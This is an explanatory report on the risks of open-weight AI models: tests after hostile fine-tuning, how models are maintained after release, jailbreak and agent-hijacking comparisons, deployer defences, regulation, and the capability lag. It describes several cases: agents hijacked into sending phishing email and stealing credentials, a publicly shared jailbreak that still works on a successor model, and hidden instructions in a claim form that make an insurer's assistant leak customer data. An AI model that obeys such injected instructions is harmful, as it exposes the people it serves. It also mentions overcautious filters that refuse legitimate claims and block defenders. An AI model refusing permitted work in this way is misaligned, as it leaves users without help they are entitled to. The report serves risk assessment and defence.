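Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this level, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 even after hostile fine-tuning, it was probably below High too. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that attackers could already download.

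In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or beat the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

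OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that, even after this training, gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what the model could do for an attacker once the refusals were gone. But it shows only what one team managed to do, so the true worst-case risk could be higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

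Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so their comparison probably underestimates what other open-weight models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, which is a cautious error for a release decision. But if developers ask only whether a new model is much more dangerous than existing ones, they can allow danger to rise slowly over many releases. If each of ten successive models were 3 percent more capable than the best before it, none would stand out, but the last would be about 34 percent more capable than the model that preceded the first. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

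Few developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems* identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards.

### Skills that defenders need too

Hostile fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on the hardest puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. All versions scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, which require a series of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints.

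Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the hardest set. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but someone searching published software for flaws on a private computer could fail that often without being noticed.

The small gain from fine-tuning is weak reassurance about newer models. By July 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol could complete most of the CyberGym cybersecurity tasks with its safeguards off. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is still true, open-weight models with similar skills could appear by mid-2027, and an attacker might only need to remove their refusals.

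Filtering training data looks much harder for cyber abilities than for biology. A developer can leave out most of virology and still have a good general assistant, but programmers want a model that understands software flaws so they can fix them. *Open Technical Problems* lists this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering. A developer that publishes the weights also can't reserve the strongest cyber abilities for customers it has checked, the way the developer of a closed model can.

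gpt-oss's failures suggest that removing text about hacking might not be enough. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its mistakes had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising ideas. Developers are working to correct these faults because they make a model worse at ordinary work. A future open-weight model that plans better and uses tools more reliably would probably also be better at hacking, even if its developer added no new material on the subject.

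## What happens to open-weight models after release

The fine-tuning experiments show what someone could do to a downloaded model. It is harder to find out what developers and users do in practice, because nobody sees most of the copies and developers publish little about how they maintain their models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* surveys the documents that accompanied ten popular model families released in 2025 by the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Six of the ten documents mentioned selecting training data for safety, in passages ranging from about a sentence (Alibaba, Google) to a full section (IBM). Only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile fine-tuning. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies. They may have done some of these things without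 writing about them.

### What seven developers have published

The table below combines that survey, Dombrowski and colleagues' search for tests of models without safeguards, and four sources on particular companies: Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. "Not found" means that reviewers looked for a practice and didn't find it, though the company may still have it. "Not searched" means that none of these reviews covered the question.

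| Developer | Safety tests published with the weights | Channel for reporting flaws | Companion filter | Controls on its own hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Yes, including hostile fine-tuning | Bounties for closed models; gpt-oss not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Meta (Llama) | Tests without safeguards not found | Not searched | Llama Guard | Not searched |
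| DeepSeek | Tampering tests not found | Email address; policy and bounty not found | Not found | Monitoring mentioned, without details |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Tampering tests not found | Not searched | Qwen3Guard | Not searched |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Safeguard results not found for GLM-5.2 | Not searched | Not searched | Access to GLM-5.3 limited to chosen partners at first |
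| Mistral | Not searched | Not searched | Shieldstral | Not searched |

It matters at least as much to deployers whether a company publishes new weights to correct safety faults and whether it tells them about faults. The reviews did not cover either practice at any of the seven companies. The closest evidence is that Stanford CRFM found no recommended defences from DeepSeek for outside developers who build on its models.

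DeepSeek has the most complete row, but its reporting channel offers little. The company's website has a "report a vulnerability" link that opens an email address, but Stanford's reviewers found no account of what happens to a report. DeepSeek's terms of use also forbid testing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission. A researcher can still test a downloaded copy, but has no clear way to get a fault corrected.

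*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and those with open flagship models scored higher on average than those with closed ones. Scores in the open group varied widely, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 out of 100 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. The lowest score, 14, went to xAI and Midjourney, which keep their main models closed. The index measures disclosure rather than safety. Wan and colleagues also found that companies of all kinds disclose especially little about how people use their models after release.

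Companion filters, which deployers can run alongside a model, are another exception. Alibaba, IBM, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral have published one each. Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and the company says it performs as well as filters seven times its size.

### How often developers change a published model

Hugging Face publicly records each change a developer makes to a model's files on the site. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 percent of models had fewer than five recorded changes. The median time between changes was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days. This would happen if developers usually upload several files in one sitting and seldom come back. Some very long records are misleading because software automatically saved the weights after every training step.

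The researchers sorted changes into corrective, perfective and adaptive ones. In ordinary software, these terms mean repairing faults, improving something that already works, and adjusting to new conditions. A safety fix could be either corrective or perfective, so these categories cannot show how many changes developers made for safety.

Users may also find it hard to tell that a model has changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports an average of 12 changes per model to the files that hold the model itself, compared with four to its documentation. Counting each change as a new version would give about 524,000 versions, but developers had declared only 3,471, fewer than 1 percent of that total. The files that changed most often were in a security-focused format, which protects a computer from malicious code hidden in the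 file but doesn't make the model more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

Suppose a company replaces the weights on its model's Hugging Face page with a safer checkpoint but keeps the model's name. A law firm that had downloaded the old checkpoint could not tell from the name that its copy was out of date.

These records cover only the developer's side, so they don't show whether users move to newer versions. Download counts are little help, because a download may replace an older copy or sit unused, and one company's automatic systems may fetch the same file hundreds of times. Stanford CRFM found no usage figures for DeepSeek's R1 beyond the download count on Hugging Face. The share of deployers who install a safer version is therefore unknown, although it largely determines how much good the new version does.

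Moving to a newer model doesn't always stop a known jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly shared jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on every harmful request they tried with its successor, V4-Pro.

### Why a release cannot be undone

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but to do the same with gpt-oss-120b it would have to replace the file on every computer that holds a copy. *Open Technical Problems* reports over 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face. If one download in 100 became a lasting copy, each month would add more than 30,000 copies, mostly on machines whose owners OpenAI could not identify. Anyone with a copy can keep running it without permission or an internet connection, and can pass it on.

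An expiry date or remote off switch would not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can run them using software that doesn't enforce it. Researchers have considered stronger locks. One would tie a model to special chips, which few people have. Another would encrypt the weights so that only the developer could prepare inputs for the model, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. A developer could also keep part of the model on its own servers, but answers would be slower. With any of these locks, users could no longer run and change the whole model freely, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

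According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The 2026 policy report *Beyond the Binary* argues that current rules are not equipped to handle the resulting risks.

The period just before release is therefore unusually valuable, and some developers have begun to use it. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During those two weeks, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's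 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released. A gap like this gives outsiders a chance to examine a model while the developer can still change its plans, though Moonshot may have had commercial reasons for it.

A two-week delay could reveal a fault but leave too little time to fix it, since Anthropic needed longer than that to repair Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The developer must therefore also be willing to extend the delay. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

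### Copies without safeguards

People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards and then shared them, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Others have trained models for particular malicious tasks. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Bengio and colleagues describe modified open-weight models as the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

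The number of altered text models doesn't show how many people use them, or for what. Some uses are legitimate. Paulus and colleagues needed such models to write attacks for their research, as did Franco, and a security worker may want one for the same reason. But a person with bad intentions can download the same models, and doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards.

Hugging Face has content policies, but sites like it struggle to identify and remove models that break them. One approach is to trace a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. Current methods would need millions of comparisons to chart a whole site, and they can't yet handle a model merged from several parents. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current marks undetectable.

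### How open-weight models compare in tests

The US government has published the best-known comparisons. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

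The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", which suggests a political interest in the result. But a gap of 94 to 8 is too large for presentation to explain, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and run a similar test. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through DeepSeek's service, so the results don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek uses on its own servers.

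Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better in some respects. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI's automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to take longer to break than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

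SaferAI, a non-profit, reached a harsher result, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The SaferAI and CAISI evaluations agree about practical hacking tasks. They may differ elsewhere because CAISI's hacking requests openly stated their harmful purpose, which makes refusal easier.

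CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on, and the open-weight models without any added filter. Deployers would normally receive the models this way, so the comparison is useful to a company choosing between them. But it doesn't separate the effects of a model's training from those of its filters. A deployer who adds a good filter to GLM-5.2 should get better results than CAISI did.

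The broadest comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the published summary of the talk by Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies doesn't give this figure in the talk, saying only that there has been much less progress where attackers can change the weights directly. The summary doesn't name the models or explain the calculation. If the figure refers to time, an open-weight model would take 20 minutes to break where a closed one takes five hours. The figure is best read as a rough indication from an experienced team.

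### Openness or low spending

Part of the gap comes directly from openness, because the classifiers that helped strengthen closed models run on the developer's servers and are not in the weights that people download.

But some of the evidence points to differences in effort. The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. If the 8 percent is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything, which is about a third of R1-0528's rate. This suggests that a developer can make an open-weight model much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's were. It doesn't make gpt-oss robust, though. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show 'profound susceptibility'* reports that Cisco researchers found serious flaws in open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral.

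Other tests also show differences among open-weight models. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk". Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude on familiar safety tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower. Fixed tests tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, so these results don't show that Kimi would resist an expert attacker as well as Claude would.

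An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when Struppek and colleagues ran it through DeepSeek's own service, where the company controls the weights, the filters and the accounts. DeepSeek could have blocked it there as any closed developer could, so the model's openness cannot explain why it still worked.

Closed models also differ widely. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of breaking them varies more than a hundredfold. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. For a single closed model, Davies's times varied 30-fold with the kind of request, twice the reported gap between open-weight and closed models.

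The two explanations are probably connected. *Open Technical Problems* notes that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. A company can keep safeguards in place for every user of a closed model, but users of an open-weight model can remove them. This could make a developer less willing to spend money on safeguards for an open-weight model, even those that would protect the many users who leave them in place.

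A cleaner test would compare an open-weight and a closed model made by one developer at about the same time, both with the same filter and with no filter. No one has run this test yet, but the existing evidence suggests that developers' low effort on safety is a large part of why some open-weight models are so easy to jailbreak. Openness matters more once an attacker changes the weights, because no developer has yet found a safeguard that is hard to remove.

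### What open weights contribute to safety

Publishing the weights makes independent testing much easier. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and could examine the same weights that other users download. Outside testers of a closed model rely on the developer for access, which can go wrong, as when a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Open weights also allow experiments that are impossible through a chat window, including work on latent adversarial training and tamper resistance. UK AISI says its Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its work.

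Bengio and colleagues report that developers of closed models frequently adopt safety techniques that others first developed on open-weight models. Counting only the harm that people do with open weights is therefore misleading, because it leaves out this benefit.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. UK AISI calls this a dependable base that providers can't alter or withdraw. A hospital that has tested one checkpoint on its own records can keep using it without disruption from a faulty update like GPT-4o's or a suspension like Fable 5's. But any weaknesses in the checkpoint remain, so this stability is most useful to deployers who test new versions and install the good ones.

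Weak refusals sometimes help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so the company used GLM-5.2. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

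Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Attackers can use the same tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. The Hugging Face case shows that overcautious filters can do harm in an emergency, but one case isn't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The developer of a closed model could meet the same need by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although a team not approved before an attack may have to wait.

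Finally, people other than the developer can repair an open-weight model. Astroware AI and Mistral publish filters that work with other companies' models, and a university or a business can fine-tune a model to refuse more reliably and share the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could have repaired GPT-4o in this way. If a developer abandons an open-weight model, an outside repair may be the only one available, but deployers still have to hear about it, trust whoever made it and install it themselves.

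## What the difference means for defending AI systems

Alder and Birch, two fictional insurance companies, each have an AI assistant that reads customers' claims, looks up policies and sends email. Alder pays to use a closed model as a service, while Birch downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on old claims. On March 1, an outside researcher discovers that hidden instructions in a claim form can make either assistant email another customer's details to a stranger.

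### One flaw, two companies

The researcher reports the flaw to the developers of both models. The closed model's developer has a team for such reports. It reproduces the attack within a day and deploys a retrained classifier on March 4, but keeps the report confidential. The open-weight model's developer lists only an email address and doesn't reply to the researcher, and nobody tells Alder or Birch about the flaw.

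The new classifier protects Alder from March 4, without Alder doing anything or knowing about it. The next day, Alder's assistant starts refusing genuine claims in which a customer wants a copy sent to a broker. Alder's engineers spend three days looking for a mistake in their own software before the developer's support staff mention the new classifier. Alder can't adjust the classifier, so its employees handle those claims by hand until the developer releases a better version on March 20.

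Birch learns of the flaw on March 12, when the researcher publishes a general description. That evening, it stops the assistant from sending any email without an employee's approval. Over the next week, it adds a free companion filter and tries versions of the attack in several languages. On March 22, the open-weight developer publishes new weights. These lack Birch's fine-tuning, so Birch repeats it, tests the result and deploys the new checkpoint on March 31.

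Birch now has better evidence about its fix than Alder has. Birch tried the attack 200 times on the new system, and it never succeeded. For that version of the attack, this rules out a success rate above about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Alder has only the developer's statement that it fixed the problem. Alder could run its own test if it knew what the attack was, but the result would hold only until the developer's next change.

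Alder still had the better month. Attackers could exploit its assistant for three days after the discovery, and Birch's for 11.

### What each deployer has to do

Alder can't retrain the model, but it should keep a set of ordinary claims and known attacks and run them through the assistant every week, so that it notices a change within days. If the developer offers a fixed, dated version of the model, Alder can use that, although the classifiers around it may still change. Alder also needs a second supplier or a way to work without the assistant, since a suspension like Fable 5's could last weeks. Requiring approval for outgoing email from the start would have limited the damage before anyone knew of the flaw.

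Birch has to do all of this except prepare for a supplier to change or withdraw the model, and it also takes on most of the work that Alder's developer does:

| Task | Available tools | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for reports of flaws and new weights | The model's Hugging Face page, security news | Staff time |
| Red-team the assistant | Published automated attacks such as PAIR and TAP | Staff who can adapt the attacks to the product |
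| Filter requests and answers | HaloGuard, Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral | Computing for every request, false positives |
| Update the model | New weights from the developer, if any | Repeating the fine-tuning and the tests |
| Monitor use | Logs and the filter's alarms | Staff to review alarms |
| Limit what the assistant can do | Approval steps, restricted accounts, sandboxes | A less convenient product |

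Computing for occasional tests and repairs is cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 finding a text that could hijack Gemini 2.0. Retraining HaloGuard 2.0's answer filter took about an hour on two chips, or roughly $6 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Paying people to review alarms costs far more. At two minutes per alarm, the alarms from Larch's filter would take about 370 hours to review for every 10 million requests, or $18,500 at $50 an hour.

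Birch may be able to pay for some of this with what it saves on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices for each developer's own service, so a company running the model on its own machines would have different costs.

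The Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists ten principles for running AI agents safely. They include giving an agent only the permissions its job requires (known as least privilege), keeping auditable records and being able to interrupt the agent. Some of the ten are well established, while methods for managing several agents at once are still being researched. According to the report, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that organisations often leave out known precautions. But nobody appears to have counted how many deployers of open-weight models filter requests, install updates or do any of the other work in the table.

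### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date and give companies that build on a model the information they need. A developer is exempt from both duties if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

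This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep monitoring a model after release and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They should also take their release method into account and make sure their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily that anyone publishing the weights of a very capable model would struggle to do this.

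Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. Many leading open-weight models are below that threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about half the threshold. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The developer of Birch's model might therefore have no obligations to Birch under these rules, including any obligation to give notice of the flaw.

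Fine-tuning the model would not make Birch responsible for it as a developer either, because under the Commission's guidelines that happens only when the changes use more than about a third of the original training computation. But if Alder and Birch operate in the EU, data protection law applies to both. A company that learns of a leak of personal data has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

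In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. California requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Neither state exempts open-weight models as such, but California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimates for those four open-weight models.

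None of these laws sets a deadline for fixing an ordinary jailbreak, and the insurers' flaw would be too minor to count as a critical safety incident. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most measures for managing AI risks are still voluntary. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but so far does not cover open models.

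### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can block a dangerous request to its closed model, but the person who sent it may soon be able to send the same request to an open-weight model. How much the safeguards achieve therefore depends partly on how long that takes.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed models in general ability. For each day from January to May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It measured ability with an index that combines many tests, and recalculated the index repeatedly from random samples of the scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher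 outright. The true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and some of the best closed models are never released.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, but it warns that open-weight models may not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

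Newer figures show a similar lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached on an Epoch AI hacking index six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

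Some tests show almost no gap. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which according to Axios was better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released less than three months earlier. In November, the security company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several test applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them per run, more than any of the five closed models tested. But the test did not include Anthropic's models, and the results depend partly on A Security's own software, which ran four agents at once.

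The gap is much wider on other tests. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall for hacking ability in a joint British and American assessment in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to when open-weight models can help with a particular crime. An open-weight model may already be good enough for a thief who needs a common flaw in a small company's website, but a thief who wants to take over a well-defended network may have to wait.

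### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Suppose that 100 criminals could each cause $10,000 of damage with a closed model or $6,000 with the best open-weight one, and that the closed model's safeguards block 80 of them. If those 80 give up, the safeguards prevent $800,000 of damage. If they all switch to the open-weight model, the safeguards prevent only $320,000. Once an open-weight model is just as good, the safeguards prevent damage only from criminals who don't bother to switch, but they still block some honest users by mistake.

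Those who think safeguards mainly burden honest users can point to signs that criminals do switch to models that are easier to jailbreak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, expects some companies to add guardrails and others not to. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, he says that even if every responsible company did so, "it only takes one bad guy" to get around them, though he still thinks the effort is worthwhile. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic also found that weaker models could do the tasks that had caused the alarm.

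AISI argues that delay is useful because, while a new ability exists only in closed models, developers can give defenders access to it and restrict everyone else. This gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time" before a similar open-weight model appears. By then, the closed models may have newer abilities, and their safeguards will be delaying wider access to those.

The best evidence that defenders can use such time comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the public. Mozilla then fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model was not the only cause, since Mozilla had also become much better at using such models, according to its *Behind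 the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Although the count doesn't show how many of these bugs criminals would have found, it is evidence that a well-staffed defender can fix a lot of bugs within a lag of several months.

A fix helps only once it reaches users, and publishing it before then can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Firefox already sends updates every week, so the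 researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send.

Few organisations can respond as quickly as Mozilla. If a hospital needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system, delaying an attack by six months gives it at most a warning. Preparation time therefore helps most with widely used software that updates automatically, because one team's work can then protect millions of people.

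The next test of this argument may come soon. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027.

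AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its test is a fair guide to what an equivalent open-weight model could do. But no human defenders watched the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still advised organisations to reassess their risks.

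On this evidence, safeguards on a closed model are worth the inconvenience to honest users when they cover abilities that open-weight models lack, especially if defenders use the time before those models catch up to fix weaknesses. They are much harder to justify for tasks that anyone can already do with a downloaded model. Developers should therefore regularly compare their filters with what the best open-weight models can do, and loosen those that no longer prevent misuse. This applies mainly to hacking. AISI says its results can't support conclusions about other abilities, and a six-month delay might matter far more if the danger were a biological weapon.

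The argument also concerns only people who misuse a model themselves. The flaw in the insurers' assistants let a stranger use a customer's own assistant against that customer. Fixing it protects Alder's customers whatever other models exist, because an attacker can't persuade Alder to switch to a weaker one.

### Fixes that a host can apply

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. This host may be the developer, a large cloud provider or a specialist such as Fireworks or Together. It can do much of what the developer of a closed model does for its customers. If Birch had used a host, the host could have protected Birch and every other customer with a single update. But Birch would also have faced Alder's problems, since a host can change the model without notice or stop offering it.

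Hosts don't seem to use this position much against hacking. Ament and colleagues met no refusals and set off no safeguards at any provider they used, including Z.ai itself. They had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. This is one experiment with one model, and a provider may have noticed something without acting on it. Still, monitoring over time should catch days of attempts to build attacks on a popular browser.

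A host could also check who its customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Hosts could similarly ask customers to register if they want to use an open-weight model for hacking, and apply ordinary filters to everyone else. But a customer who chose an open-weight model for privacy may not want a host to read its requests, and attackers would look for the host with the weakest checks.

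An attacker who wants to avoid hosts needs their own or rented hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of the model that Z.ai has also published, has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte chips. Renting eight such chips at $3 an hour each would cost $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for two days. That price would deter a curious teenager more than a ransomware gang. The company renting out the chips could check a customer's identity and payment details, but it usually can't see which model the customer is running.
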